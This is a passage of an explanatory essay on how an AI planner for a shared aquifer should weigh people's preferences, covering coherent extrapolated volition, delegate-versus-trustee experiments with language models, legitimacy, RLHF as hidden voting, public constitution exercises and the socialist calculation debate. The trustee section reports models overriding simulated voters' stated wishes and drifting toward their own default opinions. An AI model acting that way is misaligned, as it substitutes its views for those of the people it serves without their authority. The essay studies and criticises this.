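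The reply succeeds, but it justifies only some corrections. Under it, a planner can correct the farmer's belief about the depth of the aquifer but can't disregard her stubbornness or her dislike of being told what to do, since neither is a mistake about what a cap on pumping would be like.

### Coherent extrapolated volition

The most ambitious proposal of this kind, by the AI theorist Yudkowsky in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), goes well beyond correcting facts. He suggested that the first superintelligent AI should work out what humanity would want under better conditions, and act on that. He starts with the example of Fred, who asks for box A because he thinks it contains a diamond, when the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky calls box A Fred's decision and box B his volition.

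Extrapolation takes the AI from a person's decisions to their volition. The AI would start with a detailed model of each person's mind and predict how their wishes would change if they knew more, thought faster, were more the person they wished to be, and had grown up further in the company of others. The third condition can reverse a wish even if the person learns nothing new about the options. Suppose Fred decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but believes that hatred never justifies killing and hopes to outgrow it. If the AI predicts that a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the killing, then killing Steve is not part of Fred's volition.

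Yudkowsky proposed three measures of how far to rely on such a prediction:

- spread, which is how unpredictable the extrapolated wish is;
- muddle, which is how far it contradicts itself;
- distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as they are now.

Box B is a short distance from Fred's present view, since he would agree as soon as he looked inside. If the distance were long, he would not understand his own extrapolated wish.

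The AI then looks for coherence, meaning strong agreement among many people's extrapolated wishes with no strong opposition. A clear, strong wish held by 10% of humanity might offset a weak, muddled one held by 60%, so the AI needs interpersonal comparisons as much as Harsanyi's planner does. Where extrapolated wishes conflict, it mostly avoids acting. Preventing something takes less agreement than steering humanity towards a particular outcome, and a distant wish counts for more as a warning than as an instruction. If the predictions are too chaotic, the AI leaves the question open, calls a programmer or shuts itself down.

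If half the valley's farmers would still want to pump after learning everything, and the other half would want a cap, a planner that holds back lets the pumping continue, which favors the first half. Three fully informed farmers could also still hold the rankings that produce the cycle among the cap, quotas and free pumping. Extrapolation resolves disagreements that come from error, but for the rest an operator still needs an aggregation rule and faces Arrow's theorem.

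Yudkowsky was dissatisfied with his own rules for conflict and made them optional before he finished the essay, because a system that requires compromise makes it almost impossible to agree to stop compromising. He wanted a sufficiently strong majority to be able to rewrite the system, and he regarded the extrapolation as a starting point from which humanity would choose something better. This leaves minorities exposed, and he accepted as a real possibility that 80% of humanity might vote to disenfranchise the other 20%. He still refused to write in a bill of rights, because he thought he would get some of the rights wrong and that programmers who determine the outcome have taken over the world. The safeguard he considered was a Last Judge, a person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no. In his scheme, the programmers may switch the system off but may not steer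 it.

### Whether there is one informed standpoint

All these proposals assume that a fully informed version of a person would have a definite set of preferences. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that this is unworkable. To compare a life on the land with a life in the city, the informed farmer has to know what each would be like for her, and a description may not be enough, because some experiences can't be understood without having them. If she lives the possible lives one after another, she begins the tenth remembering the other nine, and no longer experiences it as somebody who has only ever farmed. If she forgets each life before starting the next, each verdict comes from someone who knows only one life, and the verdicts may conflict. In the passage that Murphy (1999) quotes, Sobel says that the limitations idealisation removes help shape our capacity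 to value things as we do. Rosati (1995), in *Full Information Accounts of the Good*, examines the same ideal, describing it as a "birds-eye point of view" over all the lives a person might lead.

*Against utilitarianism*, a forum post by the writer Gwern, collects several replies. Gwern replies that the argument requires an ideal judge who never errs, a standard no moral system could meet. Stephen Campbell would compare the lives in pairs and accept a ranking that is accurate without being perfectly precise. Anton Tupa denies that the judge has to live the lives, since knowing facts about them may be enough. A commenter on the post suggests that if some informed versions of a person prefer one life and others prefer another, neither life is better.

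The commenter's suggestion is the most useful one for an operator, because it lets the planner act wherever every reasonable way of informing people gives the same result. Any informed version of the farmer who mistook 100 units for 1,000 will want the pumping to slow down, as long as she still wants water in 30 years, and she doesn't have to live a hundred lives to conclude this. But whether the valley should still be farmland in a century, or a town with better-paid work and no farms, is a choice between ways of life, and Sobel's objection applies to it fully. Such choices become more common as the horizon lengthens, so idealised preferences give the least guidance about distant consequences, even though those consequences were the reason to use them.

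### Delegates and trustees

Political theorists have long debated a similar choice for human representatives, who can act as delegates and do what people say they want, or as trustees and do what they judge to be in people's interest. The classic defence of the trustee is Edmund Burke's speech to the electors of Bristol in 1774. He told them that a representative owes them his judgement, and betrays them "if he sacrifices it to your opinion". The electors were still free to disagree, and by 1780 Burke had lost so much support that he withdrew from the contest for his seat.

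A planner that serves idealised preferences acts as a trustee whenever it departs from what people say they want. Fulay, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *From Delegates to Trustees*, tested language models as delegates and as trustees. They had GPT-4o write biographies of 100 imaginary American voters with varied incomes, religions and politics. They then gave four models ten proposals on contested subjects, such as immigration, abortion and the minimum wage, and five on subjects where experts largely agree: carbon emissions, genetically modified food, free trade, fluoride in water and vaccination. They also tested a version of each proposal with the opposite meaning, to check whether the wording affected the result.

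As a delegate, the model read a biography and predicted that person's vote. As a trustee, it estimated how good a "yes" and a "no" would each be for the person, from 0 to 100, in six consecutive five-year periods. The team combined the six scores with a discount factor *d*,

*U* = *u*₀ + *d u*₁ + *d*²*u*₂ + … + *d*⁵*u*₅,

and cast the vote for whichever option had the higher total. A simpler method used just two scores, one for the short term and one for the long term, and the published results average both methods.

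The operator who sets the weights on short-term and long-term effects can decide a vote. One of the imaginary voters, Maria, is a Republican arts manager who looks after her elderly parents. As a delegate, Claude predicted that she would vote against universal healthcare. As a trustee, it scored "yes" at 55 in the short term and 70 in the long term, and "no" at 75 and 50. If the short term has weight *w*, "yes" wins when 55*w* + 70(1 − *w*) exceeds 75*w* + 50(1 − *w*), which happens when *w* is below one half.

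On the settled issues, Claude Sonnet agreed with the experts 17 percentage points more often as a trustee that favoured the long term than as a delegate, and Claude Haiku did so 4 points more often. When GPT-4o acted as a trustee instead of a delegate, support for limiting carbon emissions rose from 75% to 100%. GPT-4o mini did worse as a trustee than as a delegate, and its answers depended heavily on the wording. It voted to raise tariffs in 97% of cases under one wording and to keep them low in every case under another.

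To measure bias, Fulay and colleagues also asked each model for its own opinion of every proposal, without a biography. On the contested issues, the votes moved towards that default:

| Model | Delegate votes that matched the model's default | Long-term trustee votes that matched it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 57% | 72% |
| Claude Haiku | 65% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | 63% | 83% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62% | 73% |

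The defaults leaned liberal, so the shift was very uneven. Agreement with the default rose from 19% to 62% among Republican voters but fell from 92% to 86% among Democrats. Agreement rose from 54% to 76% among people earning under $50,000, but only from 73% to 78% among those earning over $100,000.

The paper presents this as a trade-off between better-informed decisions and bias, but its evidence for better-informed decisions is weak. On the settled issues, the models' own opinions matched the experts' in 39 of 40 answers, so a trustee that simply replaced the voters' views with the model's would also have moved towards the experts. Only a test on issues where the model's default opinion is wrong could show whether the trustee was working out what better-informed voters would want or substituting the model's opinion.

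The trustee also wasn't quite serving idealised preferences. Another imaginary voter, Margaret, is a Republican with a background in business and poor health. GPT-4o predicted that she would oppose a state pension for everyone over 65 because she believes in self-reliance. As a trustee, it scored the pension at 85 and 90 and voting no at 50 and 40, because she needs the money. This didn't correct any factual mistake Margaret had made. The prompts were about how much she would benefit, so the scores left out her belief in self-reliance. An idealised preference would still reflect that belief unless it depended on an error.

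Because the voters were simulated, nobody could check whether the delegate predicted a real person's vote or whether the trustee served a real person's interests. Newer models have since replaced all four, so the percentages don't describe current systems. Making models more capable may not be enough to fix the problem, because the larger model in each company's pair moved further towards its own default on the contested issues.

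### Values in place of preferences

*Full-Stack Alignment* (Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, 2025) argues that AI systems should take values like Margaret's self-reliance as their input, because a ranking of options leaves out the reasons behind it. Someone who puts career before family out of ambition has the same ranking as someone who does so under pressure from others. Laundering doesn't solve this, the paper argues, because somebody must first decide what counts as full information and which influences distort a choice. Preferences can't settle those questions, so the operator has to bring in a view of what is good for people. The paper proposes that AI systems use "thick models of value", which restrict what can count as a value, much as grammar restricts what can count as a sentence, without settling which values are right.

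The main example is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method by Oliver Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a hard case, such as how ChatGPT should respond to a Christian girl who is considering an abortion, and asks what they would pay attention to in choosing a response. Someone who starts by saying that the Bible forbids abortion may, on reflection, care about whether the girl can talk to trusted people with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether a person who moves from one value to another in that situation becomes wiser. The method combines these judgements into a graph and uses it to identify the values that participants consider wisest. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

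This way of idealising is attractive because actual people take each step. It also separates the farmer who is wrong about the aquifer from the one who resents interference, which a vote can't do. But a planner needs quantities as well as reasons. Even if every farmer in the valley cares most about whether their grandchildren will be able to farm there, the planner still has to know how much income they would give up for it, and that is a question about preferences. The definition of a value also excludes some of what people say, because the interviews screen out slogans and anything that people want only as a means to something else. Someone whose whole position is "pro-life" may feel that the interview has replaced a conviction with something milder. Edelman and colleagues themselves describe thick models as still mostly theoretical, with few working examples.

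### Paternalism and hypothetical consent

An operator who claims to know what people would want has an excuse for ignoring what they do want. Yudkowsky recognised this danger. He wrote that in ordinary life, a helpful person should not extrapolate a friend's wishes past the point where the friend would readily agree, because people are bad at it and too fond of interfering. If the friend has heard the argument and still disagrees, the helper should defer, and nobody should believe a politician who claims to be following people's volition while they protest. Yudkowsky thought that a superintelligence needed different precautions, since a wish it granted literally could be deadly. The operator of a water planner is much closer to the politician, and the drift towards the models' defaults shows how an operator could impose its opinions without noticing.

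One safeguard is to correct only people's beliefs about means, and then check the correction with them. The planner could show the farmer the measurements from the wells and ask her to vote again. If she changes her mind, the planner can follow her actual preference instead of the idealised one. If she doesn't, it has to accept her vote or overrule her openly. This works well for a few large decisions but is much harder for a planner that makes thousands of them. The planner's explanations might also change what people want, an effect called preference shift. Fulay and colleagues hold that operators who can't ask everyone should at least tell people when a system is acting as a trustee.

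Even an accurate trustee may wrong the people it serves. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, distinguishes two ways of taking a person into account morally. We can promote something about her, such as her well-being, or we can respect something about her. A planner that imposes the cap because it is better for the farmer promotes her well-being, but she can agree that it was better for her and still object that the decision was hers to make.

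Defenders may answer that she would have agreed to the cap if she had known the facts. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin attacked a similar argument, which Rawls based on his veil of ignorance, by denying that a hypothetical agreement binds anyone. If a man would have sold a painting for $100 on Monday, before he learned its value, no court should make him sell it at that price on Wednesday.

The farmer's hypothetical consent seems to be worth more than that of Dworkin's owner, however, because she would agree only if she knew more, whereas he would have agreed only out of ignorance. Doctors rely on consent like hers when they operate on an unconscious patient who would surely want to live, but they do so because the patient can't answer. If she is awake and refuses, they may not override her because she would say yes if she understood medicine better. Most of the farmers can answer. Yudkowsky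 wrote that extrapolated volition has no moral authority, and that he would be under no obligation to change his opinions to match it. A forecast of what the farmers would want is a good reason to recommend the cap to them, but a planner that imposes the cap needs authority from some other source.

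## The case for drawing authority from a fair collective procedure

Suppose the valley's farmers hold a fair vote and choose tradable quotas, although the planner calculates that an equal cap would give them more total utility. On the first view, the planner should impose the cap. On the second, it should do so if better-informed farmers would want it. On the third, it should introduce the quotas, because the farmers chose them and had the right to choose. The planner can publish its calculation before the vote, but the calculation doesn't entitle it to overrule the result.

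People who hold the third view care about legitimacy, a right to govern that comes from how someone gained power and how they use it. Good results don't create that right. If a stranger broke into the pump house and set every pump to the ideal rate, the farmers would be better off, but they could still object that nobody had put the stranger in charge.

### Why disagreement calls for a procedure

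Gabriel starts from Rawls's observation that people who reason carefully still reach different beliefs about what matters. Even if a designer found the true moral theory, Gabriel argues, evidence and argument wouldn't persuade everyone of it. A planner built on that theory would impose values on people who reject them, and if the planner were powerful, this could become a form of domination. The designer should therefore look for principles that people can accept as fair while still disagreeing about the rest.

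This argument counts against both earlier views. An operator who adds up utilities and one who protects the worst-off farm will divide the reservoir differently, and neither can prove the other wrong.

Gabriel considers three sources of fair principles. The first is an overlapping consensus, in which people support the same principle for different reasons, as many religious and secular traditions support human rights. Human rights would stop the planner from cutting off a household's drinking water, but they don't settle how fast to run down an aquifer. The second is Rawls's veil of ignorance. Gabriel thinks people behind it would want safety, probably some human control, and perhaps priority for the worst off. But that agreement is hypothetical, a weakness Dworkin found in Rawls's own argument. The third is actual voting and discussion, which Gabriel thinks can show both that a principle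 is justified and that people have endorsed it. He suggests that systems making decisions for a whole country may need this kind of endorsement.

The argument depends on the moral assumption that people are free and equal. A farmer who thinks hydrologists should run the valley rejects that assumption, so the procedure, like its rivals, imposes something on her. It imposes less than they do, because she can campaign for rule by hydrologists and might win.

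### Explanations and appeals

John Danaher's *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) described what happens when a planner has no such endorsement. Algocracy is government by algorithms that leave people little chance to take part in public decisions or understand them. Danaher argued that it threatens legitimacy even when the decisions are good. He doubted that people could either resist such systems or accommodate them without giving up other things they value about public decision-making.

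Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, is more hopeful about what explanation can achieve. He asks what those who govern use their power for, how they use it, and whether they are the right people to have it. Good results answer only the first question. He argues that to use power in the right way, those who govern must take no more of it than they need, follow clear rules that people know in advance, and face challenge and removal if they break them. To be the right people to have it, they need authorisation from those they govern.

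Lazar illustrates this with a town that decides to appoint 100 litter constables. A computer picks them at random, notifies only the people it picked, and keeps no record. The next day, a stranger claiming to be a constable orders you to pick up some litter. You cannot check the claim, and Lazar concludes that the town has failed to give the constables authority, although it meant to. People must be able to find out whether someone is governing them legitimately, and they need explanations to do so.

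On this account, the operator owes explanations mainly to the whole community and only partly to the person who lost water. A reasonably competent citizen should be able to judge the system without having to follow every decision. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) summarises Lazar's view that an explanation must show that the training data are suitable evidence, that the process is robust, and that the system makes the right decisions for the right reasons. The valley's operator could publish the well measurements, the forecasts and the aggregation rule, and set up a panel to hear farmers who think the model is wrong about their well. Long-range forecasts are harder to explain in this way because nobody can check them against the outcome until years later. Until then, citizens can examine only the method and its record so far.

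Lazar allows that a good enough end can justify exercising power without authority if there is no less objectionable way to achieve it. If the aquifer were a month from collapse, the operator might be right to impose the cap, but the farmers would still have a complaint.

### The vote hidden in preference training

Developers already combine thousands of people's judgements to train chatbots, though they don't call it a vote. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the pooled training that Wojtowicz and colleagues analysed, a statistical model scores responses using people's comparisons of them. The usual model, the Bradley–Terry model, assumes that people prefer a response with score *r* to one with score *s* with probability 1/(1 + *e*^−(*r* − *s*)). Developers then adjust the chatbot to produce high-scoring responses. An operator could train a planner the same way by having people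 compare plans.

The model treats disagreement as error in measuring a single shared quality. When people want different things, fitting it amounts to counting votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, a survey published in June by Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), sets out the proof. Suppose the model has unlimited data and can give each response any score. At the best fit, each response's predicted share of comparisons won equals its actual share. A higher score always means a higher predicted share, so the scores rank responses by how often each one beats a randomly drawn alternative. This ranking is the Borda count, which developers who train in this way use even if they don't recognize it.

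They also inherit its faults. For example, adding a near-copy of a losing option can make that option win. Suppose 60 of 100 residents prefer the cap to quotas, so the cap wins. Someone then adds a badly drafted copy of the quota plan, which everyone likes a little less than the original. The cap still wins 60% of its comparisons, but the original quota plan wins 40% against the cap and 100% against the copy, an average of 70%, so it now wins. This is a practical problem because chatbots produce many near-copies of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe a repair that gives less weight to responses with many close neighbours, but somebody has to define what counts as close.

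### A minority that cares more

Suppose 100 residents compare draining a marsh with keeping it, and each option's worth to them is measured from 0 to 1. For sixty residents, draining is worth 0.2 and keeping is worth 0. For the other forty, draining is worth 0 and keeping is worth 1. Keeping has the higher total utility, 40 to 12, but if everyone always picks the option they prefer, draining wins 60% of the comparisons.

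People choose less consistently when they hardly care, and this helps the minority. In the Bradley–Terry model, a person for whom two options differ by *g* picks the better one with odds of *e*^(*βg*) to 1, where *β* measures how sharply choices respond to utility:

| *β* | The sixty who pick draining | The forty who pick draining | Overall share for draining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73% | 0.7% | 44% |
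| 20 | 98% | almost none | 59% |

The result changes when *β* is about 8. Below that, the majority hesitate so often that the minority win.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculated how much welfare can be lost by relying on such comparisons. They define a method's distortion as the best achievable average utility divided by the average the method delivers, in the worst case. In the marsh example with *β* at 20, the ratio is 0.40 to 0.12, or 3.3. They proved that if each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below about *β*/2, which here is 10. A vote between two options can reach that figure. If one option gives 99 people a gain of just over 0.001 each and one person a loss of 1, the 99 choose almost at random but favour that option slightly, which is enough for it to win. The one person's loss is then about ten times the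 others' combined gain.

Standard training can do worse, with a distortion of at least about *β* when *β* is large. Developers usually also keep the trained model close to the original, which can make the distortion grow exponentially with *β*. An alternative called Nash learning from human feedback looks for a mixture of responses that no other mixture beats on average, and it achieves the *β*/2 limit. In the three farmers' cycle, it would pick each option a third of the time. But these are worst-case guarantees, and Nash learning would still choose draining the marsh when *β* is 20, because with only two options it follows the majority of comparisons.

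Better data would help the forty more than a better rule would. Halpern and colleagues report that, under certain conditions, two comparisons per person can reveal how many people hold each pattern of preferences, which is enough to maximise any social welfare function. The time people take to answer may also show how much they care.

On the third view, outvoting the forty isn't necessarily wrong. The residents may know that each has one vote and think that fair, as people do in elections. But they can't accept a rule nobody has told them about, so the hidden vote fails Lazar's test even when it gives a good result.

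### When training overrules everyone

Real models can't give every response a score of its own, because they have to judge responses that nobody has compared. They calculate scores from features instead. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, studied the simplest case, in which the score is a weighted sum of fixed features. They proved that for a broad class of training methods, including the usual one, there are cases in which everyone prefers one response and the trained model scores another one higher. An invented choice between four plans for a dam shows how:

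| Plan | Size | Flood protection | Rank for 80 residents | Rank for 20 residents | Trained score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large dam | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.13 |
| Medium dam | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 1.27 |
| Slightly smaller dam | 0.9 | 1.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.22 |
| No dam | 0 | 0 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to all the residents' comparisons gives a weight of about 0.86 to size and 0.40 to flood protection. All 100 residents prefer the slightly smaller dam to the medium one, but the model scores the medium dam higher. In five of the six pairs, the plans differ a lot in size and 80% of residents favour the bigger dam, so the model gives size a positive weight. The medium and slightly smaller dams differ by only 0.1 on each feature, so getting that pair wrong barely worsens the fit.

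Ge and colleagues also designed a rule that avoids the fault, and *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains how it works. The rule ranks options by how many majority contests they win, and places them one at a time. It skips any placement that no set of weights could produce, or that would put an option above one that everybody prefers. For the dam, it gives the same order as the 80 residents. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) proposes another algorithm, which produces fewer such violations than standard training but doesn't eliminate them.

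Halpern and colleagues note that complete agreement is rare in practice. The result is still damaging because every standard voting rule passes this test. The failure also occurs in more complex models, according to their survey.

Bachmann and colleagues suggest testing for faults like this from the outside, by treating the whole AI system as a social choice function. The system receives a request *X* and the stated preferences *P*₁ to *P*ₙ of everyone it affects, and produces an outcome *Y* = *f*(*X*, *P*₁, …, *P*ₙ). The operator decides what *f* is, so it isn't counted among the *n* people. Auditors can then count how often the system breaks a condition, such as that nobody should get a worse outcome by stating their preferences than by staying silent. They can also run the system with and without people's preferences. If everyone prefers the outcome produced without them, something has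 gone wrong.

The proposal also covers fairness over time, which matters for a planner that makes many decisions. Under one version, a group that makes up 40% of the people should be able to influence at least 40% of the decisions. The forty people who love the marsh might then lose the vote on it but win others, whereas under simple majority voting they could lose every time.

Auditors would need to interpret the results with care, because a system that ignores everyone equally passes a test for equal treatment. People also can't rank every possible outcome, so the auditors would have to predict many preferences with a model, which could have the same faults as the system under test.

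### Procedures that people have tried

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) tested a more open procedure in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*. Their Habermas Machine, named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helped small groups in Britain discuss issues such as immigration and the minimum wage. Each member wrote an opinion. A language model drafted several group statements, a second model predicted how each member would rank them, and a voting rule used these predictions to pick one. The members then criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it.

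More than 5,000 people took part across the experiments. Participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and discussion through the machine left groups less divided. The voting rule is explicit, although it counts predicted votes. However, the groups were agreeing on the wording of a statement that had no consequences for them. People might be harder to satisfy if the statement set their water allowance.

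In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022) had people play a game for money. Four players, some with more coins than others, chose how much to pay into a common fund. The fund grew by 60%, and a rule divided it among them. If the rule shares the fund equally, players get back only 0.4 of each coin they pay in, so they earn the most by contributing nothing while the others contribute. The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players to design a rule that people would vote for. Real players tried its rule and one designed by humans, then voted on which to use for another round.

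The AI's rule won majorities against the standard alternatives. It rewarded players for the share of their own coins they contributed, and gave almost nothing to those who contributed less than about half. The researchers warned that a system trained to win votes could lead to a tyranny of the majority. Such training doesn't reward the system for protecting a minority whose votes aren't needed to win. The researchers didn't propose handing government to AI.

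Two AI companies have asked the public what principles their chatbots should follow. In 2023, one of them, Anthropic, worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, to invite about 1,000 Americans to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on one another's proposals. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. The team turned the most widely supported statements into a constitution, a list of principles for training a model. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own constitution. A model trained on the public constitution did about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's, and showed less social bias. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) treats this as encouraging for public participation, but points out that the process is a kind of majority rule.

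*Collective alignment*, published by OpenAI in 2025, compared public views with the company's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave. About 1,000 people in 19 countries ranked possible responses to contentious requests and gave their reasons. They mostly agreed with the document. OpenAI drew up possible changes based on the disagreements, adopted some, and postponed or rejected others.

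A procedure in Japan has more political force. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, a report on a workshop held in Seoul in July 2026, describes a party called Team Mirai. Citizens tell its chatbot about a problem, and the chatbot asks further questions and drafts a proposal. If enough people support the proposal, the party's lawmakers may submit it to the national legislature. The party won eleven seats in the lower house in February 2026, with almost 7% of the vote. Many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, and it puts divisive questions to a direct vote. Authority rests with the lawmakers, whom voters can remove, rather than with the AI.

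### Who takes part and who writes the questions

Critics of the third view say that procedures favour the people who take part. Anthropic, for example, asked only Americans about a chatbot that people used in many countries. Gabriel cites a review of 84 AI ethics codes that found that the largest share came from companies and that Africa, South and Central America and Central Asia had little representation.

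An advantage of open participation is that people who care more are more likely to turn up. If half of the sixty who mildly favour draining the marsh stay at home, the forty who oppose it win by 40 votes to 30. But turnout also depends on free time, so forty people who work night shifts might lose however much they care. Choosing participants at random avoids this problem. One project at the Seoul workshop picked fifty residents of a district by lot to discuss climate policy, while an online platform collected opinions from everybody else. A random sample doesn't give extra weight to people who care more, though discussion gives them a chance to persuade the others. It also can't include people outside the population it is drawn from, such as those not yet born.

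The other objection is that whoever frames the questions shapes the result, as happened with the badly drafted copy of the quota plan. *C3AI* (2025) notes that in Anthropic's exercise, the researchers grouped and rewrote the public's statements by hand before training. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) names the four team members who did this. AI makes it possible to ask many more people open questions, but it also gives the interviewer more influence. The Cooperative AI Foundation mentions a project in which an AI moderator interviewed 81,000 people. Some workshop participants pointed out that such a moderator decides what to ask, what to remember and how to report the answers.

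Part of this influence is easy to limit. Team Mirai receives the chatbot's summary only after the citizen confirms that it matches their experience, and the researchers in Anthropic's exercise could have asked participants to approve the rewritten principles. Influence over which questions to ask is harder to limit. Bachmann and colleagues suggest leaving questions about the process to a council advised by experts, but somebody has to choose the council and the experts, and Gabriel acknowledges this threat of a regress.

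Those who draw authority from a fair collective procedure don't need to start from a perfectly fair one. In Seth Baum's example, men voting under unfair rules made the rules fairer by giving women the vote. On Lazar's account, it matters more whether people can later challenge the procedure and replace those who run it.

By that standard, the companies' exercises gathered advice. Participants could not overrule OpenAI when it rejected a change, and withdrawing their support from either company would have had no effect. At the end of the Seoul workshop, 57 participants voted on 33 statements about AI and democracy. The statement with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. For example, an operator that earns a fee on every unit of water might gladly let the farmers vote on how to share it but still decide how much to pump.

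## The case against having a single planner

Even if the valley's farmers agreed in a fair vote to hand their pumps to a planner, people who hold the fourth view would advise against it. They want farmers to keep control of their pumps and settle conflicts through trade, local rules or negotiation. The essay *Preferences don't get aggregated* illustrates the idea with a shop that has one tomato left. Your plan to buy it works only if nobody else plans to buy it, and a higher price leads other shoppers to cook something different. On this view, a society needs people's plans to fit together, but nobody has to combine their preferences into a single ranking.

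Opponents of a single planner make three claims, which writers on both sides often run together:

- the calculation is too large;
- much of the data doesn't exist until people act;
- a planner that could run a society would put too much power in one place.

Faster computers help with the size of the calculation, but they do little about the missing data and may worsen the concentration of power.

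### Mises and Lange on prices

In *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920), the Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises considered a state that owns all the means of production. The state can let people trade consumer goods, and can learn from their trades that one cigar is worth five cigarettes. It can also decide that it prefers 1,000 hectolitres of wine to 500 of oil. Choosing how to produce things is harder. To get more power, for example, it could harness a river or extend a coal mine. These projects take years and use different amounts of steel, labour and land, so the state needs a common unit to compare their costs.

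In a market economy, money is the common unit for comparing resources. Firms bid against each other for steel and land, so the prices reflect what other firms could do with them. If the state owns all the steel and land, nobody bids and there are no such prices. A list of physical quantities can't replace them, because it doesn't show whether saving ten tons of steel is worth an extra 500 hours of labour.

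Mises accepted that a state-owned firm inside a market economy can calculate, because it can use market prices. A planner for one aquifer is in the same position, since it can look up what pumps and electricity cost. His argument therefore hardly affects such a planner, though it would apply to one that ran the whole economy.

The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in 1936. Vilfredo Pareto and Enrico Barone had already shown that the prices a socialist economy needs are the solution to simultaneous equations. Critics objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations in practice, and Lange answered that a planning board would not have to. It could start with any prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and repeat until supply matched demand. State-employed managers would treat these prices as real ones and choose the cheapest way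 to produce.

Suppose a board releases 10 units of water a year to the ten farms, and each farm values its first unit at 10 and its second at 3. At a price of 1, every farm orders two units, so the board raises the price. Once the price passes 3, each farm orders only one unit, and orders match supply. The board has found a workable price without asking anyone what water is worth. But if it counts everything the pumps can lift as supply, no shortage appears for ten years, the price stays low, and the aquifer runs dry. The board can find a price for a given supply by trial and error, but somebody has to decide how much water to supply.

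Almost thirty years later, Lange thought computers had made his critics much easier to answer. Because a machine could solve the equations in under a second, his reply would now be "so what's the trouble?" He described the market as a computing device from before the electronic age. He granted that some problems were too complex for any computer, and that actual sales would have to confirm the computer's forecasts.

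His argument about time matters more for long-term planning. Today's prices reflect today's conditions, but large investments change those conditions and may create new wants. He pointed out that nobody wanted a television set before there was a television industry. He therefore thought planners should base long-term investment on shadow prices, the values a mathematical model assigns to scarce resources given a chosen goal. When every farm is pumping two units, one unit left in the aquifer is worth 8 to the valley, because it delays the day the water runs out. A charge of 8 per unit would stop farms from pumping the second unit, worth 3, but not the first, worth 10. Farmers who pump for free would face that charge only if somebody imposed it.

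### Hayek on knowledge

In *The Use of Knowledge in Society*, Hayek (1945) accepted that economists could write down the conditions for the best use of resources. He denied that this was the problem a society faces, because nobody has all the data the equations need. Much of the relevant knowledge is about particular circumstances of time and place, such as which machine is idle this week, and it is scattered among the people on the spot.

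Prices let people respond to facts they don't know. In Hayek's example, tin becomes scarcer because a mine has closed or someone has found a new use for it. Its price rises, and manufacturers all over the world use less of it without knowing why. A central board would have to collect the facts first. *The Use of Knowledge in Society* adds that the board's statistics would lump together things that differ in location or quality, although those differences may determine what someone should do.

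Some facts are harder to collect than others. A sensor can report the water level in a well. Only the farmer knows that her lower field stays damp until June, but she might say so if asked the right question. Nobody, including her, knows what she would grow if water cost three times as much, because she would work that out only when it happened. *The Unjustified Shift in the Debate Toward Statics* (2014) argues that defenders of planning evaded this difficulty by assuming that all the information was available and unchanging, which made planning look like a matter of solving equations.

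People also have reasons to misreport what they know. According to Jacek Kochanowicz's introduction to the 1990 edition of Mises's essay, Hayek replied to Lange that the managers in Lange's scheme would own nothing, so the board would need some way to motivate them and stop them from cheating. The board would also need many inspectors to check whether each manager had chosen the cheapest method.

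### What faster computers change

The foreword to the same edition repeats a quip by the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko, who said that even computers would need 30,000 years to draw up a complete and consistent plan for a single year. At least part of that calculation is now easy. Suppose people want 10 units of water and 5 of electricity. Pumping a unit of water takes 0.2 units of electricity, and generating a unit of electricity takes 0.1 units of water. Producing 10 and 5 is too little, because each industry uses some of the other's output. Allowing for that gives 10.5 and 7. Allowing for the extra inputs gives 10.7 and 7.1, and the figures soon settle at about 10.71 and 7.14. With many industries, the same calculation solves

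*x* = *Ax* + *d*,

where *d* lists what people want, *A* lists what each industry needs from the others, and *x* is how much each must produce. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, ran 90 rounds of it for 2,600 industries in 0.008 seconds.

Planning under uncertainty is much harder. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) cites proofs that the time needed to find the best plan can grow exponentially with the size of the problem, and that in some versions no algorithm can find it at all. It also cites work showing that decentralised decisions sometimes need exponentially less computation. But the proofs are about finding the best plan in the worst case. Markets don't find that plan either, and a planner can be useful without finding it. So we should expect approximate plans, but the size of the calculation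 is no longer a strong reason to reject planning.

A faster computer can't solve for *d* and *A* if nobody knows them. Cheap sensors and AI interviewers can collect far more local knowledge than Hayek's central board could have, which weakens his argument where people already have the knowledge and will share it. But sensors and interviewers can't record what a farmer hasn't discovered yet. A planner can learn such things by experiment, as Lange's board did with prices, but to do so it has to let farmers make choices and watch what they do.

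Hayek's argument also has a limit that matters for delayed effects. It supports letting the farmers choose their crops, because they know their own fields. But no farmer knows how much water the whole aquifer holds or when it will run dry, so somebody has to measure that for the whole valley.

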